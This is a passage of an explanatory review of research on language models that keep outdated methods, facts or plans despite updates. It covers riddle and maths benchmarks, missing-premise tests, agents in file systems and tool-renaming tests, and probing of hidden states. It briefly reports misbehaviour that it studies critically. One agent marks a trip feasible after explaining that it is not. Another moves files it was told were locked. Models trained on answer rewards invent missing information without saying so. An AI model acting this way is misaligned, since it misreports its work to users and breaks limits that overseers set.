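| Qwen3-32B | Puzzles | 84.2 → 96.3 | 74.3 → 38.3 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AIME | 80.2 → 73.0 | 57.8 → 57.0 | 50.7 → 46.7 |
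| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Puzzles | 89.3 → 79.7 | 80.0 → 65.9 | 73.3 → 52.8 |

On the AIME problems, QwQ-32B noticed the condition more often than its base model did, but it solved a smaller share of the problems where it noticed it. This fits the researchers' claim that reasoning models understand a condition and then override it. But QwQ's overall accuracy was only 3.3 points lower, with a margin of error of about 7 points on each score, and it was higher on the puzzles. Comparing p-pass@1 between models is also risky because each model's score covers a different set of chains. If the extra conditions QwQ noticed were in harder problems, its p-pass@1 would fall even if its reasoning was no worse.

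Qwen3-32B provides much stronger evidence. Turning on thinking made it notice the condition in the puzzles more often, but its overall accuracy on them fell by 30 points, a drop that a different mix of chains can't explain.

The test for noticing is also looser than its name suggests, because the judge is instructed to check whether part of the chain resembles any step of the correct solution and is not asked specifically about the changed condition. If the old and new solutions share an opening step, a chain could pass by writing that step.

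The maths scores have a more basic problem: three of the six maths examples printed in the paper have faulty answers.

- One asks for every real x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another assigns the digits 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, with a to f consecutive in some order, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The key gives 1/36. Choosing 1 to 6 for the consecutive digits gives (30 − 24)/504 = 1/84, which is smaller.
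- A third asks for the least possible value of a + b, where b can be any number above 1. There is no least value, because b can always be closer to 1.

A model that checks its work carefully would lose marks on these maths problems, so some of the reasoning models' apparent failures may be correct answers. The puzzles have simpler answers and are better evidence of rigidity.

### How much of a chain follows the old method

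The researchers also measured how far a chain drifts towards the original solution. They split each chain into paragraphs and used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then compared each paragraph with two reference solutions, one to the original problem and one to the altered problem. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution:

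contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution ÷ all paragraphs

A chain with 9 such paragraphs out of 20 has a ratio of 9/20 = 0.45. p-pass@1 barely changed up to a ratio of about 0.4, but fell sharply above that. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the ratio rose as the chain got longer, so the models appear to have started on the altered problem and drifted back to the familiar one.

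Embedding similarity is a weak measure of which method a chain uses, though. Both reference solutions describe the same rabbit problem in similar words, and the ratio assigns every paragraph to one or the other, even a paragraph that only restates the question. A paragraph that considers Fibonacci growth and rejects it will probably count as contaminated. A sound chain can therefore have a ratio well above zero, which may partly explain why accuracy doesn't drop until the ratio reaches 0.4. Scoring several independently written correct solutions would show how high the ratio gets when the reasoning is correct.

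The ratio is also useless outside a test, because a user with a new problem has no reference solutions. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* therefore suggests watching for three patterns in the text:

- **Interpretation overload**: the model keeps reinterpreting a plain condition, sometimes changing its reading partway through the chain.
- **Input distrust**: the model decides that the question contains a mistake. One model treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo.
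- **Partial instruction attention**: the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the latest or most prominent.

Mentions of typos and repeated rereading are easy to search for. Partial attention is harder to detect because the evidence is something missing from the chain. The researchers don't measure how many bad chains these signals would catch or how many good ones they would wrongly flag, so a monitor based on them would first need testing on ordinary questions.

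One possible remedy is to add a hint that the problem contains no typos and that the model must follow the instructions as written. In tests of three versions of the hint, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. On the original AIME problems, the model scored between 69.9% and 75.7% with a hint and 72.8% without one. The hint therefore helps somewhat on the altered problems and barely changes accuracy on the original ones, but most of the failures remain.

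Cutting the thinking short worked better on the altered problems but badly hurt accuracy on the originals. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B scored 51.5% on the altered AIME problems but only 28.7% on the originals. Longer reasoning can also help on altered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 26.5% on the altered MATH500 problems at low reasoning effort and 38.5% at high effort.

### Newer models and better evidence of the old method

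A more reliable way to detect an old method is to work out its answer in advance. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026) does this with a benchmark called AtmosCoder-Bench. It has 67 altered textbook problems, or "traps", each with a stored program that applies the old method. A model counts as caught only if every number it returns is within 2% of that program's output. The old method's answers differ from the correct ones by at least 13%, so a correct answer can't be mistaken for the old method's.

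The researchers also counted a trap only if the model could solve the original problem, to avoid confusing rigidity with general weakness. Across nine configurations (models with reasoning on or off), the failure rate on these traps ranged from 36% for the weakest to 3% for the strongest. On one trap, seven of the nine returned the predicted wrong answer. The hardest traps fell outside the range where a standard approximation holds.

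Turning on reasoning reduced failures for every model in this study, the opposite of the usual pattern in ReasoningTrap. The models here are newer and had to answer with working programs, and either change might explain the difference. The 3% figure probably makes performance look better than it is, because GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it.

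AtmosCoder-Bench also tests whether models keep a method when they should. It includes 1,730 versions of its problems with new numbers and 2,180 with new wording, all of which need the original method. Accuracy hardly changed on either set. Models can therefore reuse a method reliably when nothing in the problem contradicts what they have learned, and a general sensitivity to small changes doesn't explain the trap failures.

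The test should examine the calculation rather than its description. In one air pollution problem that required Turner's coefficients, the response from GPT-5.5 with reasoning stated that it used them, but the calculation used Briggs's. An embedding comparison of the text could easily have classified the response as using the required method.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in recent models on questions that require no calculation. They took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which the calendar alone explains.

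Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the real ones. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided this, so not all strong models fail this way.

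Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

None of the models used an extended thinking mode, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore show that models can fall back on a habitual approach without a long chain of thought, but not how these models would do if they could reason at length before answering. Some altered riddles are also odd questions. "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" has no obvious literal answer, and "How is this possible?" suggests a trick even when there isn't one, though people mostly coped with the same wording.

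### Dropping a method that still works

Replacing one fact in a multi-hop question should leave the method alone. The preliminary study in the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues tested this with 300 *MQuAKE* questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini extracted the ordered list of relations from the model's reasoning before and after the edits, and the researchers compared the two lists position by position:

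similarity(R₁, R₂) = [sim(r₁₁, r₂₁) + sim(r₁₂, r₂₂) + …] ÷ max(n, m)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the two lists, n and m are their lengths, and sim is the embedding similarity of the two relations in the same position. The sum stops at the end of the shorter list. Dividing by the longer length penalises missing and extra steps.

One question from the paper asks for the occupation of the spouse of the author of *Three Sisters*. The original list of relations is [author, spouse, occupation]. For illustration, suppose identical relations have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0.3. Four possible lists after an edit would score as follows.

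| List after the edit | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| author, spouse, occupation | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 | 1.00 |
| author, spouse, nationality | (1 + 1 + 0.3)/3 | 0.77 |
| author, spouse | (1 + 1)/3 | 0.67 |
| author, nationality, spouse, occupation | (1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 | 0.40 |

The formula is flawed because it scores the last chain, which reaches the occupation despite an unnecessary step, lower than the chain that stops at the spouse. The early extra step shifts every later relation out of position. A measure that allowed for inserted steps would score this chain more fairly.

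None of the four editing methods (MeLLo, PokeMQA, EditCoT, and MEMIT, which changes the model's weights) scored above 0.65, roughly the score of a three-step chain that loses its last step. Some chains did break off or change direction, as in the Regina Ip and Chiavari cases. It's unclear how much of the average loss comes from such changes, because the study has no baseline for how similar two chains would be without an edit.

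The comparison also isolates the effect of the edit better for MeLLo and PokeMQA than for EditCoT. For MeLLo and PokeMQA, the researchers ran the same procedure with the original facts in place of the edited ones, so the facts were the main difference. EditCoT's "before" chain came from ordinary prompting, so its score mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the rewriting procedure.

Methods with higher similarity also answered more edited questions correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as support for keeping the reasoning separate from the new facts, which is the idea behind their repair method, DecKER. A comparison of four methods can't establish that, because a chain that breaks off lowers both scores regardless of the cause. DecKER has perfect similarity by design because it uses the same list of relations before and after an edit.

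### Code that should stop using a function

A model's method is easier to observe when it writes a program, because the functions it uses are visible in the code. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, first asked three small Llama 3 models to solve standard Python tasks. They then told each model that a function or operator it had used was deprecated, and asked for the program again. In some prompts they also named a replacement.

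All three models usually kept using the old function or operator, though the 3B and 8B models (3 and 8 billion parameters) followed the new information more often than the 1B model. But on factual questions about capitals and Olympic winners, the larger models relied more on what they had learned in training. The effect of model size on how models treat an update therefore depends on the task.

Programs that adopted the change were correct less often when the prompt named a replacement than when it only declared the old function deprecated. Naming a replacement should have made the task easier, because the model could swap the names and leave the rest of the program alone. The 8B model was also much more likely than the other two to include both the old function and its replacement.

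Some of this behaviour is defensible. A deprecated function normally still runs for a while, and the researchers counted a program that still used one as correct if it passed the original tests. Programmers also sometimes include both an old and a new function so their code works with several versions of a library. The models complied least when told that an operator was deprecated, a claim that is reasonable to doubt in Python. A fairer test would state that the old function has been removed and name the library version the program must run on. Feng and colleagues' coding questions use real library changes, and the supplied facts improved the results very little there too.

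### Problems that no method can solve

A change can also remove information that every method needs. The model should then ask for that information or give an answer that is conditional on it. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, give an example in which [n] means the sum of the factors of n. The original question asks for 11, which is [12] = 28. The altered version defines [n] only for n below 10, so [11] is undefined, but the model applied the definition anyway and gave the original answer.

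Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing-premise problem as one that had exactly one answer until one condition was removed. They built 582 of these by deleting a number from questions in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and checking by hand that the result was unsolvable.

In 95.5% of its chains, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt about whether the question could be solved, on average by the second step. Yet it pointed out the problem and declined to answer only 16.5% of the time. Its responses averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 for the intact questions, and it spent much of the extra text rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long chain, declined 46.9% of the time and used about 200 tokens per response.

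The 95.5% is hard to interpret without the rate for intact questions, because a chain counts as suspicious if even one step expresses doubt, and R1's chains for these problems averaged 54 steps. Still, the early timing of the doubts suggests that R1 often detected the fault and continued anyway.

Doubt is therefore an unreliable warning sign. In ReasoningTrap, a model that suspects an error in the question is usually going wrong, but here the suspicion is correct and the mistake is to abandon it. The hint that a problem contains no typos would mislead a model if the question were missing a number.

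Training may encourage models to carry on without information they need. Tong and colleagues scored responses from 0, for silently inventing the missing information, to 100, for asking for it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers lowered Qwen3-8B's score on their 274 problems from 22.81 to 8.66, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 37.1% to 64.6%. This kind of training doesn't always lower the score, since it slightly raised Llama-3.1-8B's, from 3.28 to 6.18.

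GPT-5 scored 20.07, the highest of the existing models in the comparison but below the 50 points for simply declining to answer. GPT-5 also judged the responses, though human graders agreed with about 98% of its verdicts on a sample of its own responses. Its scores for the separate types of missing information are almost the same as those of models with far lower totals, and the paper doesn't explain why.

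Models often find a fault when asked to look for one, but point it out much less often when asked only to answer the question. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with flawed science questions. When asked whether a question had a problem, Qwen2.5-72B answered yes 95.0% of the time and GPT-4 88.1%. When asked only to answer, Qwen2.5-72B pointed out the problem in 10.8% of cases and GPT-4 in 34.9%. For example, one question describes a deck with 543 club cards, from which Jake takes 561 and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93, although it identified the question as illogical when asked to check it.

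But every question in that test was faulty, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) also included sound questions. When a prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% and 78%, so it wasn't distinguishing between them.

Stronger instructions can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *PremiseSQL* (2026) tests models that turn questions into database queries. Telling the models more firmly to criticise the question made them less likely to fill in missing information silently. More of the remaining failures came from overinterpreting the limited evidence in the database when deciding whether the question was faulty.

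## Testing updates that arrive while a task is under way

In most of the tests described so far, the model had the update before it wrote anything. In practice, updates often arrive during a task. For example, a road closes after a model has planned a route, or a colleague changes a file that the model has already read. The outdated material is then the model's own plan, note or half-finished chain of thought, which may have been correct when it was written.

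Much of the research on this problem uses agents, which are models that run a series of commands or tool calls and see the result of each one before choosing the next.

### Two branches from one history

To test how an update affects an agent, researchers save the history of a task up to some point and continue it twice, once with the update and once without. Everything before that point is identical, so a difference in the next action comes from the update. Researchers need both runs because a wrong action after the update doesn't show that the agent ignored it, since the agent might have made the same mistake anyway.

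*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) used this design with a small simulated file system. The agent has to archive log files, but may move only unlocked ones. At the start, it sees which files are locked. Later, a background program flips the lock on one file and announces which file it flipped, but not whether it is now locked. The full history of events stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current state.

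For each model, the test uses 150 points at which the agent has written a correct note about a file's lock, such as "beta.log is unlocked". In one branch, the program then announces that it has flipped that lock, which makes the note wrong. In the other branch, there is no announcement and the note stays correct. Half of the flips lock the file, so the agent should stop moving it, and the other half unlock it, so the agent can start moving it.

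Their measure, update sensitivity, is the average shift in the right direction:

- When the flip locks the file: share of histories in which the agent moves it without the update − share with the update
- When the flip unlocks the file: share with the update − share without the update

Suppose the agent moves the file in 40 of 75 histories without a locking update and in 25 of 75 with it, a shift of 15/75 = 0.20. If it moves the file in 5 of 75 histories without an unlocking update and in 20 of 75 with it, that shift is also 0.20, and so is the average. A score of 0 means no net response. A score below 1 isn't always a fault, because an agent can sensibly check the lock before acting, and it gets no credit for doing so after an unlocking update.

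Comparing single decisions also avoids much of the random variation between whole runs. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models 24 tasks twice, once with the right information from the start and once with a correction partway through. In 52 of the 360 pairs of runs, the model succeeded with the right information from the start but failed with the correction, while in 20 the reverse happened. A late correction should rarely make a task easier, so most of those 20 gains are probably due to chance, and a similar number of the losses may be too. The net loss of 32 pairs, or 9%, is therefore a better estimate of the effect than the 52.

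### Fresh reasoning and old notes

When Qwen3-8B had its old notes in the prompt and chose a command without reasoning first, its update sensitivity was only 0.07, a net shift of about 10 actions in 150 histories. When it wrote a new chain of thought before acting, the score rose to 0.33, or about 50 actions. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 0.11 to 0.31.

The agent had the same outdated note in both conditions, but it followed the update more often when it reasoned. This counts against the view that more reasoning entrenches old beliefs. Combining the notes with fresh reasoning also raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.14 over fresh reasoning alone.

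Without fresh reasoning, the notes could do harm. After an update that locked the file, Qwen3-8B still moved it in 10 of 75 histories without its notes and in 31 with them. The reported differences imply that the model's sensitivity was about zero when it had neither notes nor fresh reasoning. So it wasn't responding to the announcements even without the notes, and adding them gave it a reason to move the file.

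With fresh reasoning, the model still made 21 unsafe moves out of 75. In all 21 cases, the program had also flipped the same file earlier in the task, and the model's chain of thought concluded that the file was unlocked. Mouseli and Moayedi suspected that the model was confusing the new announcement with an older one, so they labelled each announcement with its position in the task and told the model that each was a separate event. The model then made 13 unsafe moves, compared with 26 in a rerun of the original wording. At least half of these errors therefore look more like confusion between announcements than like keeping an outdated belief.

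Across whole eight-turn tasks, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the locking rule when the model didn't reason, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it did. Deleting its earlier reasoning after each turn made almost no difference in these tasks, but in sixteen-turn tasks it raised the rate from 1.7% to 4.6%. Deleting all of a model's earlier reasoning is therefore a poor general defence against outdated notes.

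Giving the model the correct state also helped less than letting it reason. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts on a set of saved histories. Placing an accurate table of every lock just before the command lowered this to 32%, while letting the model reason lowered it to 6%. Even with the table, the model often moved a file that was listed as locked. Reasoning evidently helps the model work out both the state and what the state allows it to do.

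These are small models from one developer in a very simple environment, and the notes are short statements that a model can check against a complete history. Long-term memory is harder, because the agent sees only what its memory system retrieves, and the wording of a request can cause the system to retrieve a fact that the agent has already replaced. *STALE* (2026), a test of outdated memories in agents, includes a case in which the stored information about a user's home had changed from Seattle to Austin. The agent recognised the change when asked about it directly. But when a request assumed that the user still lived in Seattle, the memory system ranked an old Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth.

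### An old chain of thought against new evidence

Some systems store a finished chain of thought and later generate the answer from it without further reasoning, though the evidence may have changed by then. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* tests this situation with questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets of multi-hop questions with supporting passages.

The researchers made two versions of the evidence for each question. One question depends on the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon, so the edited version names a different birthplace. They kept a pair only if a separate model found the intended answer in each version, which left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. Each tested model then wrote one chain of thought from the original evidence and another from the edited evidence. Crossing the two gives four combinations:

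| | Chain from original evidence | Chain from edited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Original evidence at answer time** | Agree | Conflict |
| **Edited evidence at answer time** | Conflict | Agree |

The current evidence supports the true answer in one conflict and the false answer in the other. Using both matters because a model might prefer the true answer regardless of the evidence.

The researchers tested the models in two formats. In the first, continuation, they put the current evidence in the prompt, inserted the stored chain as the model's own thinking, ended the thinking and had the model write a short answer. In the second, they sent a separate request containing the question, the stored chain and the evidence, in that order, with thinking turned off. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the current evidence when it conflicted with the chain, first for continuation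 and then for the separate request.

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 → 78.0 | 11.8 → 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 → 74.2 | 9.5 → 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 → 60.1 | 10.7 → 40.7 |

Both columns of each comparison use the same chain and evidence, so the format alone changed the result by 30 to 61 percentage points. Model size had a much smaller effect. With continuation on HotpotQA, Qwen3's rate rose only from 8.7% for the 4B model to 21.4% for the 32B model. When the chain and evidence agreed, accuracy for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B was at most 1.9 points lower with the separate request than with continuation.

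The order of the inputs explains much of the difference for Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, which lost 60% to 91% of their advantage when the separate request listed the evidence before the chain, as continuation does. For gpt-oss-20b, most of the difference came from moving the chain out of the thinking section or from the accompanying change in instructions.

The order also makes continuation an unusual kind of update. The new evidence comes before the chain, and nothing in the text shows that the evidence is newer, so the model appears to have read it and then reasoned to a contradictory conclusion. The low continuation scores are therefore a good reason for concern about systems that replace the documents before a stored chain, but systems that add each update at the end would probably do better than these scores suggest.

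Deleting the stored chain, a common test of causal faithfulness, would not have revealed any of this on its own, because deletion lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both formats. The drops differed by at most 4.7 points when the prompt contained only the supporting passages. A model can therefore benefit about equally from a chain in either format and still follow a wrong chain far more in one of them.

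Most of a chain's influence comes from its conclusion. When only the last line was kept, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B stayed within 2 points of their accuracy with the full chain. This helps explain why continuation repeats outdated answers, which appear in the last line.

The researchers also tried two ways of correcting Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. Telling the model to check the stored chain against the evidence didn't help; it followed the evidence in 12.9% of conflicts, compared with 14.1% without the instruction. Having it reason again from the current evidence raised the rate to 86.6%, close to its 90.2% accuracy when it first reasoned from the same evidence.

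The model had almost no room to check anything, so this result doesn't show that checking is useless. Its responses averaged 77 tokens, including the 68-token stored chain, which left about nine for the answer. Reasoning again took 145 tokens in total. The prompt for reasoning again also described the old chain as notes that might be outdated or wrong, so part of the gain may come from that warning.

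### A problem that changes mid-thought

A user might also correct a problem while the model is still working on it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped reasoning models partway through their chains, inserted an update and let them continue. They interrupted each model at points from 10% to 90% of the length of its uninterrupted chain. For maths problems, they first altered a condition, then supplied the original condition as the update. For coding problems, the update added or corrected details such as the allowed range of a variable.

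Accuracy generally fell as the update came later, by up to 60%. The most common problem was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and continues its original reasoning. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors caused by updates when the interruption came 30% of the way through. GPT-OSS, however, showed very little of it.

In one coding problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and the update changes the range to 1 to y. The model wrote that the original range was 0 to y, then started to count the possible scores using the new range. A model can therefore express doubt about an update and still use it, even if such doubt often leads to a failure to use the update.

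The models had some reason to doubt the update because it appeared inside their own thinking, where a user's words don't normally appear, although the instructions had told them to expect updates there. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, removed the loss on the easier maths collections, GSM8K and MATH500. It also reduced the loss on AIME and coding problems, though Qwen3 still did poorly on code. Sending the update as a new user message also worked better than inserting it into the model's thinking without that sentence. Much of the loss on easy problems therefore came from the models not trusting the update, while on hard problems they also had trouble revising work they had already done.

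The maths results may overstate how well models handle updates. Each update restores a well-known benchmark problem, so a model could recognise the problem and recall its answer. Wu and colleagues checked that models given only the altered problem almost never gave the original answer. This shows that the models were solving the altered problem before the update, but memory could still have helped them afterwards. Testing with new problems would settle whether it did.

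These results make it less clear that more reasoning helps, because the models could keep thinking after the update and many still failed. In the file-system test, the model began a new chain of thought after the update, whereas here it had to change direction partway through an existing one. That may explain why the results differ, but the two tests also used different models, tasks and wording. A direct comparison would give the same model the same update at the same point, and have it either continue its chain or start a new one with the old chain as notes.

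### An expectation that outlasts the observation

An agent can hold an outdated belief that it never wrote down. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. One agent looking for a knife went to a table and received a description that included a knife. It then wrote that it still needed to find one and kept searching.

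To find where this went wrong, the researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent overlooked what it had just observed. They stopped each case at three points and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact. Their measure is how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", minus the same preference when given only the question.

Before the action, the agents had no strong belief either way. After choosing the action but before seeing its result, they strongly expected the wrong result. The observation moved this belief slightly towards the truth, but on average it remained wrong. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. The outdated belief came from the agent's expectation about its own action, formed moments before the observation contradicted it.

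When the researchers added a correct description of the situation, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more tasks. This suggests that the agents could have acted properly on a correct belief. But the description also repeats the overlooked fact more prominently, so the result doesn't identify the obstacle very precisely. The selection of cases also partly builds in the wrong beliefs, because an agent that has just written that it can't find the knife will probably answer that there isn't one. Comparing these cases with ones where the agent used its observation would show whether a strong early expectation predicts that an agent will ignore the observation.

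An agent needs more than repeated prompts to reconsider. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek V3.2 completed 46.3% of tasks when prompted to reflect several times. It completed 49.8%, with slightly less reasoning text, when it wrote down what it expected, compared that with what it observed, and updated its description of the situation.

### Calling tools by their old names

An agent with an outdated belief may call a tool that no longer does what it used to do. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, which the agents had to figure out by trying them. Each run had five tasks. Between tasks, the researchers could reassign the names of seven tools without telling the agent. They counted a stale call each time an agent used a reassigned name.

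| Model | Stale calls per task | Runs completed with name changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.33 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.02 | 0% |

Toh and colleagues treat stale calls as a measure of belief inertia, but the raw count is unreliable. In the table, GPT-5.4 Mini made almost none because it gave up early, while Claude Sonnet 5 made more than two per task and completed every run. Some stale calls are also unavoidable, since an agent that doesn't know about a change has to call at least one old name to discover it.

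Old names also help the agent find the new ones. Suppose calling A originally read a file and calling B tested a network connection. If A now tests connections, the agent should try B next, because another tool must have taken that name. Repeating this step leads to the tool that reads files, with at most six extra calls. An agent using this efficient method would make several stale calls on purpose, so a better count would include only repeated calls to a name after the agent has seen that it changed.

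The agents generally didn't find this method and searched through the tools instead. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 194 actions to complete a run with name changes and 116 without. That is about 19 extra actions per change, whereas the efficient method should need about four on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the method requires a complete list of what each tool did before the change, and Sonnet 5 had successfully used only about 22 of the 28 tools by the end of the first task. Higher reasoning effort improved completion rates, but mostly by allowing more searching.

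When the researchers also added random failures and time limits, Sonnet 5's stale calls rose to 5.32 per task, and the model completed no runs. A failed call no longer clearly meant that a name had changed, so retrying an old name was sometimes the right response.

Letting agents keep a written record of the tools had mixed effects on stale calls. The number fell from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B, but rose from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 completed 60% of runs with the record, up from 35% without it.

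### A correct explanation with the old decision

A trip-planning task in Cape Town provides the clearest example of an agent understanding an update but failing to act on it. In *LiveGeo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 whether a traveller could drive to a shop, attend a 20-minute meeting there and drive on to a second shop within 56 minutes. The agent first judged the trip feasible, then found a notice that a collision would add 12 minutes to the first drive.

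| | Before the delay | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| First drive | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Meeting | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Second drive | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Total | 50 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Written conclusion | Within the limit | Over the limit |
| Final field | `feasible: true` | `feasible: true` |

The agent found the update, added it correctly and explained that the trip would take too long, but still marked the trip as feasible in its final field. Rounding doesn't affect the verdict, since the unrounded total is about 61 minutes. In the terms used earlier, the chain of thought is right but the committed answer is old. Software reading the field would go ahead with the trip, even though a person reading the explanation would cancel it.

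Zhou and colleagues call this decision inertia, meaning keeping a decision despite recognising that a change has invalidated it. They warn that their printed cases illustrate how failures happen, not how often, but their results for nine models on 149 tasks, each run three times, give a rough idea of the scale.

In 79.4% of the failures that the researchers classified, the agent never found the relevant change. The remaining 20.6% covers decision inertia and three other categories, including misjudging which places an event affects and choosing a replacement that breaks another requirement. Each failure has only one label, so an agent that missed one change and mishandled another might count only as having missed one. Two AI models proposed and reviewed the labels before human reviewers checked them. One of the two, Claude Opus 5, was also among the models tested.

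Another estimate of the frequency uses only the runs in which the agent saw every change that mattered. These made up 14.1% of runs when all the changes were relevant to the task, and 11.8% when unrelated changes happened as well. In 36.4% and 38.6% of these runs, respectively, the agent reported the changes correctly but made the wrong final decision. That is about 5% of all runs in each setting, or roughly 200 out of 4,023.

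Cases like the Cape Town trip make up only part of that 5%. An agent could correctly drop its old choice and then pick a bad replacement, or make a mistake unrelated to the change. Models succeeded on only 19.1% of the same tasks when nothing changed, so wrong decisions were common anyway. Measuring decision inertia properly would require counting the runs in which the agent's explanation rejects the decision it submits.

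Success fell from 19.1% to 5.7% when the task included relevant changes, and to 4.0% when unrelated changes were added. Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring. In the tasks with changes, the agent also had to copy every relevant notice word for word into its answer, and a correct paraphrase counted as a failure.

In a separate experiment, three models had an average success rate of 21.9% when nothing changed, 16.3% when the system told them about every relevant change, and 7.2% when they had to look for the changes themselves. Success therefore fell by 5.6 points when the models were told about the changes, and by another 9.1 points when they had to find them. The models made 72% to 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time, so many relied on information they had gathered before the changes.

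### When thinking again takes too long

Reasoning again after every update works only if the situation doesn't change too much in the meantime. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests agents that operate a graphical interface. In a task with a slowly moving balloon, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every trial when it kept its original action, but failed every time when it restarted its reasoning from a newer view of the screen, because of the extra delay. Adjusting the pending action to the new position took about a thousandth of a second, but this can't correct an outdated decision.

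A new plan can also become outdated while the model is still writing it. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) tested two systems that check whether the information behind a plan is still current before allowing an action. When a second relevant update arrived during replanning, both systems blocked the action in all nine attempts. Without that update, the agent took the correct action in all nine attempts on each system. Blocking prevented the agent from acting on an outdated plan, but it left the task unfinished because each system allowed only one new plan.

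## Finding the cause inside the model

When a model receives an update but still answers from the old information, it may have lost the update during processing or kept it without using it. Neither the answer nor the chain of thought reliably shows which happened. The first problem requires giving the model the update again, while the second requires changing how the model selects information.

### Reading and replacing internal activity

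A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token and what the model has computed about it so far. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from every earlier token. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's information the head passes on. Feed-forward layers then process each token separately.

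A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the current value of a variable, from hidden states alone. If it succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain that information. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a probe can succeed whether or not the model uses the information for its own prediction.

Component replacement tests which components the model uses to produce its answer. Researchers run the model on a prompt it gets wrong and on a closely matched prompt it gets right. They then repeat the failed run with one component's activity copied from the successful run. If the answer changes, that component can affect it. Replacing randomly chosen components as well shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

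### Old values that survive an update

Guo and colleagues used both methods to study stale binding, their term for answering with an old value of the right variable. Their benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), contains dialogues and logs in which values change, and a program computes the correct answer. The old and new values are both in the prompt, so the conflicts between them don't depend on knowledge stored in the model.

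They first used a simpler task, in which a list repeatedly assigns new numbers to a variable, with unrelated lines in between. Qwen2.5-7B was almost always right when the variable had only had one value. Its accuracy was 91% with two old values in a 20-line list, but 38% with eight old values in an 80-line list. Across 900 prompts it failed 333 times, and 331 of the wrong answers were old values of the same variable. Recent values were the most common. With eight old values, 44% of the old-value answers gave the most recent of them, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

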